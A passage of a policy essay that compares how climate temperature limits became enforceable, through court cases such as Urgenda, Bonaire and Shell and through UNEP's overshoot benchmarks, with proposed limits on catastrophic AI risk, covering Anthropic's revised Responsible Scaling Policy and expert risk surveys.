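| 2020 | 164.4 | 25.5% |

Much of the final drop was luck. Transport emissions fell by 4.5 million tonnes in 2020, which Statistics Netherlands links to the government's advice to stay at home during the pandemic. If they had stayed level, the total would have been

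164.4 + 4.5 = 168.9 million tonnes,

or 23.4% below 1990, and the State would have missed the target. A warm year saved about another 1.5 million tonnes of heating emissions.

Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, said the State had met the target "Not because of policy" (NL Times, *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say*). That may be a little unfair, because coal plant emissions fell by 80% between 2015 and 2020, and several plants closed. But cheap gas also made coal less attractive to power companies anyway. *The Bonaire Climate Case* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the Urgenda case a "cautionary tale" because the State made little effort for years, even though the order took effect in 2015.

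A forecast from the time of the 2018 appeal put the cut in emissions by 2020 at 23%, with a range of 19–27%. Without the fall in traffic, the Netherlands would have achieved almost exactly 23%. This rough comparison suggests that the Supreme Court's final ruling may have added little. The 2015 order could still have had an effect, since the forecast included whatever the State had already done in response to it.

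Dutch emissions rose again in 2021. Revised figures in Statistics Netherlands' *What is the scale of greenhouse gas emissions?* put them at 26.2% below the 1990 level in 2020, 24.9% below in 2021 and 30.8% below in 2022.

### Later rulings against governments

In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also converted a temperature limit into a national emissions figure, but used it differently. German law already contained the Paris limits, and the court accepted them as parliament's interpretation of its constitutional duty to protect the natural foundations of life. A government advisory council had calculated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020. The calculation assumed a limit of 1.75°C, a 67% chance of staying below it, and an equal share of emissions for every person in the world. Governments had not agreed on any of these three assumptions.

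The German climate act required a 55% cut by 2030 and specified almost nothing after that. On the council's figures, less than 1 billion tonnes of Germany's carbon budget would be left by then. The judges considered the calculation too uncertain to justify striking down the 2030 target, but good enough to show that the act postponed most of the effort, so that young people would later face drastic restrictions on their freedom. The court ordered parliament to set out the cuts after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. This went further than the court required, and the response was much faster than the Dutch State's response to Urgenda.

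In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who said that heatwaves endangered their health. The court found that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life. Switzerland had missed its own target for 2020 and had never quantified how much it could still emit. The court did not set a limit on those emissions itself. According to Verfassungsblog, the ruling gave governments little freedom over whether to aim for adequate cuts and much more over how to achieve them, but it offered little guidance on whether a particular target is adequate. That June, both chambers of the Swiss parliament responded by declaring that the country was already doing enough.

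In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what countries owe one another under climate law. The court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal of the Paris Agreement because of later conference decisions, such as Glasgow's. Countries' national pledges must therefore reflect their highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing to that goal. The opinion isn't binding, and it doesn't contain a formula for any country's share.

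### Bonaire and the missing percentage

In a second Dutch case, the judges had a temperature limit but no range like the one from 2007. Greenpeace sued on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island with a population of about 26,000. It asked the court to order the Netherlands to reach net zero by 2040, with faster cuts before then.

In January 2026, The Hague District Court ruled that the Dutch State had violated the human rights of Bonaire's inhabitants and had discriminated against them by helping them adapt to climate change later and less systematically than people in the European Netherlands (*Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*). The judges measured Dutch policy against the 1.5°C target and a UN agreement that emissions must fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030. The Netherlands had a non-binding target of cutting emissions to 55%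 below 1990 levels, and less than a 5% chance of meeting it with the measures it had proposed.

The two percentages are hard to compare because they start from different years. Applying the 43% to Dutch emissions in 2019 gives

180.1 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 102.7 million tonnes,

which is about 53% below the 1990 level. On paper, then, the Dutch target is slightly stricter than the world average. The court had two main reasons for doubting that this was enough. The target leaves out much of the country's air and sea transport, and the State had not explained why a rich country with high emissions per person should be entitled to more than an equal share.

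The judges ordered the State to write binding targets for the whole economy into law within 18 months, and to show how much the country would still emit on the way to net zero in 2050, but they didn't say what the right percentage was. Verfassungsblog describes this as an attempt to start a dialogue with politicians, some of whom had accused the courts of overstepping in Urgenda. It also criticises the judges for treating conference decisions as treaty obligations. The State now has to choose its own number, and a later court will have to judge it without an agreed standard.

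The State appealed. In July 2026, *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* (Quell, 2026) reported that an investigation by the broadcaster NOS had found the government was not acting on the order while the appeal was pending. *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the Court of Appeal largely refused to suspend the order on 24 November, so the new targets are due by 28 July 2027. But the State may leave out international aviation and shipping for now, which removes one reason for thinking 55% is too low.

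EU law requires a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 for the Union as a whole. Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reports that the State's lawyer also argued this gives a single member state only a duty to make an effort. The judges in Urgenda rejected the same objection, relying partly on the State's earlier statements. Dutch emissions in 2025 were 36% below the 1990 level but slightly higher than the year before, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Increase in greenhouse gas emissions in 2025* (2026). The country took 35 years to cut emissions by 36% and would need to cut another 19 percentage points in five years to reach 55%.

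### Shell and the step from the world to one company

Turning a global limit into a duty for a company is harder still. The environmental group Milieudefensie and several other organisations asked the Dutch courts to make Shell cut its emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030, including those from suppliers and from customers who burn its oil and gas. They won in the District Court in 2021, and AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) says people saw the ruling as historic.

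The 45% figure came from the IPCC's global pathways for 1.5°C, which measure cuts from 2010 levels. The District Court applied this world average to one company and used a different base year. But a global average is a poor guide to how much each company should cut, because some industries can cut faster than others, and a company that sells gas to replace coal might increase its own emissions while the global total falls.

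The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. According to its summary, *Hague court denies claim for reduction in Shell's CO2 emissions*, the judges agreed that Shell has a duty to citizens to limit its emissions, based indirectly on human rights. They rejected the claim because climate scientists did not agree on 45% or any other percentage for an individual company. They also thought that a limit on customers' emissions would be ineffective, since Shell could meet it by giving up its trade in other producers' fuel, which competitors would take over.

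That last argument resembles the one the Supreme Court rejected in Urgenda, that a cut by one country is pointless if others keep emitting. The cases differ, though, because closing a Dutch coal plant ends that plant's emissions, whereas a barrel that Shell declines to resell may still be burned. The argument is much weaker for oil that Shell extracts itself, because leaving it in the ground reduces supply, and competitors would probably replace only part of it.

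Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Its lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the Court of Appeal had used a broad standard to decide whether Shell had a duty, then a narrow one to decide what the duty required. According to Milieudefensie (2026), the same standard should apply to both questions, and Shell's obligations are too open-ended without a percentage. Shell maintains that the Court of Appeal was right. The Supreme Court had not ruled by early December.

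If the court agrees with Cox, judges could set a percentage by weighing everything they know about a company, much as they decide what counts as reasonable care in other negligence cases. The duty would then be enforceable, but the exact figure would depend more on the judge than on climate science. If the court agrees with Shell, companies will still have a duty, but it will be hard to prove that they have broken it.

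Other courts have held fossil fuel producers responsible without first settling their share of a temperature limit. In June 2026 a Paris court ruled that the oil company TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its products (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). In November Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green 2026) analyses what that judgment requires of environmental impact assessments, the studies of likely damage that governments need before they approve such projects. A judge can check whether a study covered the emissions from burning the oil without deciding how much oil Norway may produce.

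### Reviews, trackers and company schemes

Most governments will never face a case like Urgenda, so accountability usually depends on publicity. Every year since 2010, UNEP has calculated the emissions gap:

gap = emissions expected under the pledges − emissions consistent with the temperature limit.

Because governments agreed on a temperature limit, UNEP can report the gap between emissions and the level consistent with that limit, not just whether emissions are rising. The Dutch Supreme Court used UNEP's 2013 and 2017 gap reports as evidence that waiting would make cuts more expensive and riskier. But the gap is measured for the whole world, so a government can deplore it without admitting that it caused any of it.

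The Paris Agreement has a similar weakness. Every five years governments assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, which each is supposed to take into account in its next pledge. The first stocktake, in 2023, found that the world was not on track, but under the agreement it could not single out individual countries. The second was on the agenda at the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey. The conference failed to agree on its main political text, which, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the text and were willing to hold out for a stronger one, but they had no means of making other governments accept it.

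The agreement also has a compliance committee, which by treaty must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can ask a government why it has not submitted a pledge, but its rules forbid it to examine whether a pledge is good enough. Governments can also leave the agreement easily. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Each departure required only a year's notice and carried no penalty.

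Independent groups can criticize governments more bluntly than governments criticize one another. Climate Action Tracker grades individual countries and compares their policies with the cheapest global path to 1.5°C and with estimates of a fair contribution. Journalists and opposition politicians can then cite a specific grade. The grades matter most in countries where a bad one can lose the government votes.

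For companies, the best-known scheme is the Science Based Targets initiative, which several environmental groups and the UN Global Compact, a UN programme for businesses, launched in 2015. Its standard method for 1.5°C requires a company to cut its own emissions each year by 4.2% of their starting level, which adds up to

10 × 4.2% = 42%

over ten years. Like the District Court in the Shell case, the scheme applies a rate based on global pathways to individual companies. It can do this without a scientific consensus because companies join voluntarily. Its main sanction is embarrassment. In 2024 it marked the commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, as "removed" because they had not submitted the promised targets in time. The companies remained free to carry on as before.

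### The dispute over fair shares

Most of these schemes avoid the question that the IPCC answered for one group of countries in 2007. Consider a hypothetical rich country with 0.2% of the world's people and 0.4% of its CO2 emissions. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world can emit about another 130 billion tonnes. If every country keeps its current share of emissions, this country gets

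130 billion × 0.004 = 520 million tonnes.

If every person gets an equal share, it gets

130 billion × 0.002 = 260 million tonnes.

At its present rate, the country would use up the first amount in about three years and the second in a year and a half. If past emissions count too, it may have used up its share decades ago. There is a serious argument for each method. The first, which lawyers call grandfathering, allows for the time a country needs to replace its power stations, but it also rewards countries that have polluted heavily. The District Court in the Bonaire case counted the use of grandfathering against the Dutch State. Equal shares per person sound fairer, but they take no account of past emissions or of how much faster some countries can afford to cut than others.

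Governments have had strong reasons not to choose a formula for national shares. Large emerging economies wanted the shares left open, and rich countries would do badly under most alternatives to grandfathering. Urgenda may have made governments more careful. The Dutch State lost that case partly because it had repeatedly endorsed a 25–40% cut for developed countries by 2020 and had told its own parliament that a cut in that range was necessary. Climate conferences stopped citing the range after 2015. The IPCC, which had published it, had already stopped dividing countries into developed and other in its next report, and the range depended on that division. Governments never agreed on a successor for 2030, so the judges in the Bonaire case had only a world average to work with.

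### How much the number contributed

The temperature limits created some accountability. Without 2°C, the IPCC and the conferences would have had much less reason to focus on the scenario with the 25–40% range, and Urgenda would have had no percentage to ask for. Campaigners have also used the limits against governments that signed up to them for other reasons. The Jaegers argued that a number can be useful without proof that it is correct. The court proceedings support them, since judges cared whether the parties accepted 2°C, not whether anyone had derived it.

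But a temperature target alone was not enough to make governments and companies answerable. Shell faced the same temperature limits as the Dutch State, but avoided a specific order because no one had agreed how much a single company should cut. American emissions count towards the same 1.5°C as Dutch ones, but the United States can't be held to account under the European human rights convention because it isn't a party to it. Even in the Dutch case, where the temperature limit was translated into a national target and the law applied, the State met its target partly because the pandemic lowered emissions. A treaty with a binding emissions limit for each country would have made the decision much easier for the judges in The Hague, but most governments have been unwilling to sign one.

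For an AI limit to work in the same way, developers and governments would first have to agree on how to convert it into a requirement for individual developers, such as passing a particular test before releasing a model. Without this agreement before a dispute, a court asked to enforce a one-in-a-million ceiling on the yearly chance of catastrophe would hear experts disagree about whether a model exceeded it, and might well conclude, as in the Shell case, that the developer had a duty but no specific figure to meet. Someone would also need the right to sue or impose a fine under national law, and access to the developer's records. California's SB-53 supplies part of this by making large developers answerable for following their own published safety frameworks. This is much closer to enforcing a national pledge than to enforcing 2°C, since each developer writes its own standard.

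## What happened once 1.5°C could no longer be kept

### Recognising a breach

The year 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5°C, at about 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). That did not break the limit, which applies to a multi-decade average. But the Paris Agreement doesn't specify how many decades, so there is no set procedure for announcing that the world has crossed the limit.

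The most obvious procedure is slow. An average of past measurements describes the middle of the period it covers. If the world warms steadily by 0.02°C a year, an average over the last N years is too low by

0.02 × N ÷ 2.

An average over twenty years of measurements understates current warming by 0.2°C. Anyone who waited for that average to reach 1.5°C would announce the breach ten years late, when the world was already at 1.7°C.

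Richard Betts and colleagues proposed a faster method in *Approaching 1.5 °C* (2023). They would combine measurements from the last ten years with forecasts for the next ten, which gives a twenty-year average centred on the present. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C from 2016 to 2025. If the following decade is 0.2°C warmer, the result is

(1.24 + 1.44) ÷ 2 = 1.34°C.

That is close to the roughly 1.4°C that UNEP gave in September 2026, according to Argus Media. But half of the estimate is a forecast, which a government that wants to deny the breach can dispute.

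Another proposal treats the first year above 1.5°C as an early sign of the long-term breach. Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025) found that, for lower levels of warming the world has already passed, such as 1°C, the first single year above each level fell within the first twenty-year period whose average reached it. If 1.5°C follows the same pattern, its twenty-year period includes 2024, the first year above that level. The midpoint of the period, usually taken as the date of the breach, would then come no later than about 2034. Forecasts are consistent with this timing. In May 2026 the World Meteorological Organization put the chance that the 2026–2030 average will exceed 1.5°C at 75%, according to the Climate Centre, a Red Cross and Red Crescent research body.

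The choice of baseline causes further disagreement. The eighteenth century was probably slightly cooler than the years 1850 to 1900, and choosing one over the other can shift the warming estimate by about 0.2°C, or roughly ten years of warming at the present rate. Two competent teams could therefore date the same breach a decade apart, long enough for most of the politicians in office at the earlier date to have retired.

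### UNEP changes the benchmark

In September 2026, before the average had passed 1.5°C, UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*. According to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*, this was the first report in which UNEP called staying below 1.5°C impossible rather than unlikely. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above". The annual Emissions Gap Report followed on 21 October. In its summary, reposted by Desdemona Despair (2026), UNEP concluded that the world had lost its chance of meeting 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot, defined as a temporary excess of less than 0.1°C.

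The conclusion that 1.5°C can no longer be kept is a forecast about emissions, since average warming is still below the limit. The remaining carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C equals about three years of current emissions, and UNEP no longer considers it possible to cut emissions fast enough to stay within that budget.

UNEP then needed a new benchmark for national pledges. The scenarios it had been using came from the last major IPCC assessment and assumed that strong cuts began in 2020, which did not happen. The new scenarios begin in 2025. They also have to pass several tests of realism, which Rogelj, who co-wrote the report, described when it came out. Wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric power and underground CO2 storage can grow in the near term only as fast as current trends and planned projects allow. Other tests limit the demand for energy crops and protect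 biodiversity and food supplies. Of the scenarios that passed, UNEP chose the one with the smallest overshoot and called it the "lowest possible" path.

On this path, warming peaks around the middle of the century. It has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100.

| | Earlier 1.5°C benchmark | "Lowest possible" overshoot path |
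|---|---|---|
| Strong cuts begin | 2020 | 2025 |
| Peak warming | about 1.6°C | 1.7–1.8°C |
| Average yearly cut in emissions | 5.0% (2019 to 2030) | 5.7% (2025 to 2035) |
| Gap in 2035 if countries meet all their pledges | 25 billion tonnes | 16 billion tonnes |

The gaps in the last row include conditional pledges, which some countries will carry out only if they receive help such as foreign finance. Meeting all the pledges would cut emissions by up to 15% from their 2025 level, to roughly

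58.4 × 0.85 ≈ 50 billion tonnes in 2035.

A gap of 25 billion tonnes therefore implies a benchmark of about 25 billion tonnes, and a gap of 16 billion implies a benchmark of about 34 billion. The pledges are the same in both calculations, so the nine-billion-tonne difference comes entirely from the benchmark. Rogelj summed this up as "A smaller gap but a worse future" and warned readers not to mistake the smaller gap for progress.

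UNEP openly printed the old benchmark on the same chart as the new one, so anyone can see how much has changed. The realism tests also address part of Geden's complaint about climate advisers, who used to keep 2°C within reach on paper by assuming faster and faster emissions cuts. This time the modellers restricted their assumptions and allowed the peak temperature to rise.

Even so, the new benchmark was out of date when it appeared. It assumes strong cuts from 2025, but emissions that year were about the same as the year before, and fossil CO2 seems to have fallen only slightly in 2026. To be 18% below the 2025 level by 2030, as the path requires, the world had to cut emissions by

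1 − 0.82^(1/5) ≈ 3.9% a year.

If 2026 turns out flat, four years remain and the rate rises to

1 − 0.82^(1/4) ≈ 4.8% a year.

UNEP warned that this path will also become unachievable without strong action from 2025. If governments carry on as they are, UNEP will presumably have to choose another benchmark with a higher peak in a few years.

### Whether the world can come back down

Net-zero CO2 emissions would only stop the temperature rising. To bring it down again within decades, people have to take more CO2 out of the air than they put in. UNEP's path requires them to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes over the century and store it permanently. That is about seven and a half years of emissions at the current rate. On the IPCC's best estimate of the warming from each tonne, removing it would lower the temperature by about

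320 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.14°C.

This is less than the drop from 1.7°C or 1.8°C to 1.5°C. Part of the difference is probably because UNEP states the peak with a 66% chance and the return with only a 50% chance, so the most likely peak is somewhat lower. Cuts in methane, which leaves the air within a decade or so, could account for some of the rest. UNEP also estimates that every five years of emissions at the present level add around 200 billion tonnes of CO2 to the air and 0.1°C to the peak, so ten more years would add more CO2 than people would remove by 2100 on this path.

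UNEP says it is uncertain, for both technical and social reasons, whether CO2 removal on this scale is possible. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* reached a similar conclusion about overshoot scenarios that rely heavily on removal, and identified two ways the climate could make it harder to return to 1.5°C. If climate sensitivity is near the top of the likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, warming will peak at a higher level. Thawing permafrost will also release methane once warming passes 1.5°C, so people would have to remove more CO2.

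*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), by Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, makes the most thorough case against relying on a return to 1.5°C. They estimated that the world would need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of CO2 as insurance in case the climate responds more strongly than expected. They doubted that the world could build that much capacity, given the cost and the demand for land, and concluded that nobody can be confident temperatures will fall on the timescale governments now assume.

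They also found that a world that has gone above 1.5°C and returned is different from one that never exceeded it. Seas that have risen because ice sheets melted do not fall when the air cools, and extinct species do not come back. A return would still help a lot, because sea level eventually rises less if temperatures decline than if they stay at their peak. But a coastal town deciding this decade how high to build a sea wall can't plan on a decline that might begin in the 2060s. The islands that campaigned for 1.5°C wanted to avoid these permanent losses, so a return in 2100 would give them only part of what they asked for.

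### A duty to return

After UNEP's announcements, people disagreed about whether the target had failed. Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares* reported the September finding as a failure. In October, *Climate* (2026), from the UN regional information office UNRIC, had a headline calling the goal "no longer viable". On the same day, Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the Emissions Gap Report, said that the world "can still attain the goals of the Paris Agreement" (quoted in Shah (2026), *Five Facts You Need To Know*).

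Olhoff's statement makes sense if 1.5°C is a level that governments must return to after exceeding it. UNEP takes this view, calling 1.5°C the "central benchmark for climate ambition" and describing its overshoot path as still aligned with the Paris Agreement because warming stays well below 2°C and then falls. On this reading, the limit has become more demanding. Staying well below 2°C would allow warming to settle at 1.8°C, but a duty to return to 1.5°C requires governments to go beyond net zero and pay for carbon removal, possibly for decades. The longer they delay, the more carbon they will have to remove. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "an overshoot of ambition" in response, according to Free Press Journal's *World set to breach 1.5C warming limit but route back remains open*.

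A limit does little to restrain governments today if they can break it and still meet it later. Oliver Geden and the economist Andreas Löschel raised this problem in 2017 in *Define limits for temperature overshoot targets*, where they called on governments to set bounds on how far and for how long the temperature may exceed a target. Without such bounds, a politician can keep supporting 1.5°C at any level of warming, as long as someone else is expected to bring the temperature down later.

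A simple measure of overshoot is the number of degrees above the limit multiplied by the years spent there. Suppose that warming passes 1.5°C in 2030, rises in a straight line to a peak and falls in a straight line to 1.5°C in 2100. With a peak of 1.7°C, the total is

½ × 70 × 0.2 = 7 degree-years.

With a peak of 1.9°C, it is

½ × 70 × 0.4 = 14 degree-years.

Both worlds stay below 2°C throughout and return to 1.5°C by 2100, but the second has twice as much overshoot and a much greater risk of permanent damage.

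UNEP has now published figures that could serve as the bounds Geden and Löschel asked for, namely a peak of 1.7–1.8°C and a return by 2100. Like the odds attached to carbon budgets, these figures come from scientists, and governments have not adopted them. Governments' main decision at the 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, mentioned the "magnitude and duration of any temperature overshoot". But the figures it recognised were the emissions cuts for no or limited overshoot, including 60% by 2035 relative to 2019, according to *COP30’s Global ‘Collective Effort’*. Less than a year later, UNEP found that a path with no or limited overshoot no longer existed.

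A duty to return to 1.5°C is probably the best interpretation of what governments promised, and it is more useful than declaring the target dead, because 1.6°C is still much better than 2°C. But it is a weak constraint on the people now in office. A minister who approves a gas field in 2026 will not be around to answer for the temperature in 2100, and a world that follows UNEP's path exactly still has a 50% chance of failing to get back to 1.5°C. Debra Roberts, an author of the September report, told journalists that governments would have to rebuild climate governance around overshoot, and that "None of our plans are prepared for that" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

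### The failed pact in Antalya

Governments first had a chance to respond within weeks, at the November 2026 conference in Antalya. It was the longest in the history of the climate talks and ended two days late, on 22 November, without an overarching agreement. The last general statement by governments about 1.5°C is therefore the one from Belém, with its outdated emissions cuts.

Countries at COP 31 were divided over fossil fuels rather than the temperature limit. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the European Union threatened to walk out unless the main text mentioned the need to "transition away from fossil fuels". It claimed that 130 countries supported a roadmap for this. The Arab Group, the African Group and the Like-minded Developing Countries bloc did not, nor did some of the poorest countries and small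 island states. Many developing countries were ready to accept the pact without the fossil fuel wording, although they thought it offered far too little money. The EU and its allies then turned the pact down.

Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and much of their account comes from unnamed sources, so there is reason for some caution about the blame they place on the EU. Carbon Brief reports that developing countries also objected to indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for helping countries adapt. In both accounts, the dispute was about fossil fuels and money.

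Vagueness had helped governments agree on 2°C in 2009, but it didn't help them here, because they now had to decide what to do about coal, oil and gas. Even the island states, which had the most to lose, disagreed about how to meet the temperature limit they shared. Some joined the EU in demanding the fossil fuel roadmap, while others went to the hosts to oppose it.

Governments at the conference also could not agree on further guidance about what a national pledge should contain or on the programme for speeding up emissions cuts. Both would have made the limit more practical, and they will go on the agenda of the next session. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035. This is closer to what critics of temperature limits have long recommended, because each country can measure its own electricity use and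 the group could go ahead without waiting for everyone else.

### Whether people gave up

Hulme had predicted that people who thought of 1.5°C as a point of no return would stop trying after the world passed it. Climate Analytics, a research group that has long supported the 1.5°C limit, had a similar worry about UNEP's September report. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the group complained that the report barely mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. On this view, a message that the world will exceed the limit and later return to it needs to come with a plan, or people will hear only that the target has failed.

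There is very little evidence on whether the breach led people to despair. The best-known survey, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021), came out well before it. The survey asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Many young people were evidently despairing when 1.5°C was still officially within reach, so similar answers today would not show that the breach caused them. A proper test would follow the same people over time, or tell only some participants about the overshoot, and then compare what they are willing to do about climate change.

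Companies have been weakening their climate targets since about 2024, as Hulme's theory would predict. But American politics changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to companies losing hope in 1.5°C and how much to their fear of the White House.

### Limits on AI

Global temperature could fall back below a limit after exceeding it, but nobody could reverse human extinction or a lasting loss of human control caused by AI. After either outcome, a government could not treat the breach as temporary and promise to undo it by 2100.

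A limit on the probability of catastrophe is slightly different, because the probability can rise above the limit and fall again without the catastrophe happening. But the period above the limit still counts. Suppose the yearly risk is one in a thousand for ten years, after which governments bring it down to Russell's proposed ceiling of one in 100 million. The chance of a catastrophe during those ten years is

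1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%,

which is as much risk as the ceiling would allow in a million years. If the world survives, it has been lucky, and no later caution can make up for the risk it took. The same is true of an ice sheet that might have collapsed during an overshoot. With AI, the entire case for a limit may rest on harms of this kind.

Voluntary limits on AI have also changed, in one case before anyone established that a developer had crossed them. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and the company committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily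 pause training of more powerful models".

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy without that commitment. It said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section of recommendations for the whole industry, a section on the company's own safety roadmap, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also provides for published risk reports with external review.

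Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while competitors went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes this passage and reports that the company had expected the industry to reach a consensus on the risks, which had not happened. In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

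The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games failed because of this same incentive. The Dutch State made a similar argument in Urgenda, that its own emissions were too small to matter, and lost. Anthropic's argument is stronger in one respect. A country that cuts emissions doesn't usually make the others more reckless, whereas a careful developer that stops might lose its influence over how the technology develops. But each leading developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none will pause.

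Critics saw the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the earlier policy was worded as unconditional, and that Anthropic's employees had never described it as depending on what other companies did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely agreed, and that some no longer trusted AI companies' safety commitments at all. Their complaint fits the 2023 policy better than the later ones, because by 2025 the policy contained a clause about competitors that showed readers the commitment was conditional.

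Anthropic also kept revising the policy, issuing four more versions between April and 8 July 2026, after four in the whole period from September 2023 to May 2025. It is hard to hold a company to a limit it can rewrite every few weeks, even though some of these revisions may have been minor and a young field has good reasons to update its rules. The 1.5°C limit has been harder to change. UNEP could replace the scenario it used to judge governments' pledges, but it could not alter the limit itself, because changing the treaty would take the agreement of nearly 200 governments.

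## Whether AI risk has a quantity that could play the part of temperature

Two competent teams can date the breach of 1.5°C a decade apart, but neither doubts that the world is close to it. They can agree on that much because global temperature has four useful properties:

- Several independent groups observe it every year.
- It tracks harm, since a warmer world is more dangerous in most respects.
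- It follows from a measurable cause. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C.
- Governments and courts can trace that cause to particular countries and companies.

None of these properties is perfect, but together they allowed Dutch judges to get from a global limit to a percentage for one country. Each of the main candidates for AI lacks at least one of them:

| Quantity | Do independent groups observe it every year? | Does it track harm? | Does it have a measurable cause? | Can people trace it to actors? |
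|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through emissions |
| Yearly probability of catastrophe | No | By definition | No | No |
| Training compute | Partly, as some developers keep it secret | Yes, but the link drifts | Yes | Yes |
| Measured capability | Yes, but tests go out of date | Loosely | Partly | Yes |
| Serious incidents | Partly | Only harm that has already happened | Rarely | Sometimes |

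### The yearly probability of catastrophe

Enforcing a ceiling of one in a million per year requires knowing the current risk. For catastrophe as a whole, the only figures now are people's opinions. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

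Two more recent surveys asked about less extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a standing panel of experts made in May and June 2026. The panel had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks, who rated AI with dangerous capabilities among the most severe.

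| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | Median 0.08% |
| | | 2050 | Median 1% |
| | | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2030 | Median 1% |
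| | | 2050 | Median 5% |
| | | 2100 | Median 10% |
| 272 experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

Much of the difference between the surveys comes from their questions. A single severe hurricane can cause losses of $100 billion, while the panel's question was about more than 800 million deaths. But the researchers in the 2023 survey all answered the same question and still disagreed enormously. That question also had no deadline, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly risk.

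The panel's figures do allow a rough conversion. If a 10% risk by 2100 is spread evenly over 74 years, the yearly risk is

1 − 0.9^(1/74) ≈ 0.14%,

or about one in 700. The 2% figure for slow progress works out at about one in 3,700. Even the lower of these is some 270 times a ceiling of one in a million. A government that took the experts at their word would have to conclude that AI development was already over the limit.

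A developer could reply that these are only beliefs, and the people who collected them would partly agree. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same complaint about a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk argues that the precise figure makes the claim sound scientific when no data support it. That is a fair criticism of the figure, though it doesn't show that the risk is low. Shendruk also later describes the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, much sooner than a decade, which is an example of how easily people lose a probability's deadline when they repeat it.

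Experience can't settle the matter either, at least not while things go well. Suppose that one person puts the yearly risk at one in a million and another puts it at 1%. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. The first person was almost certain this would happen, but the second also thought it likely, with a probability of

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

An observer who started out undecided between them should now favour the first by only

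1 ÷ (1 + 0.90) ≈ 53%

to 47%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million, the world would need about three million safe years, because

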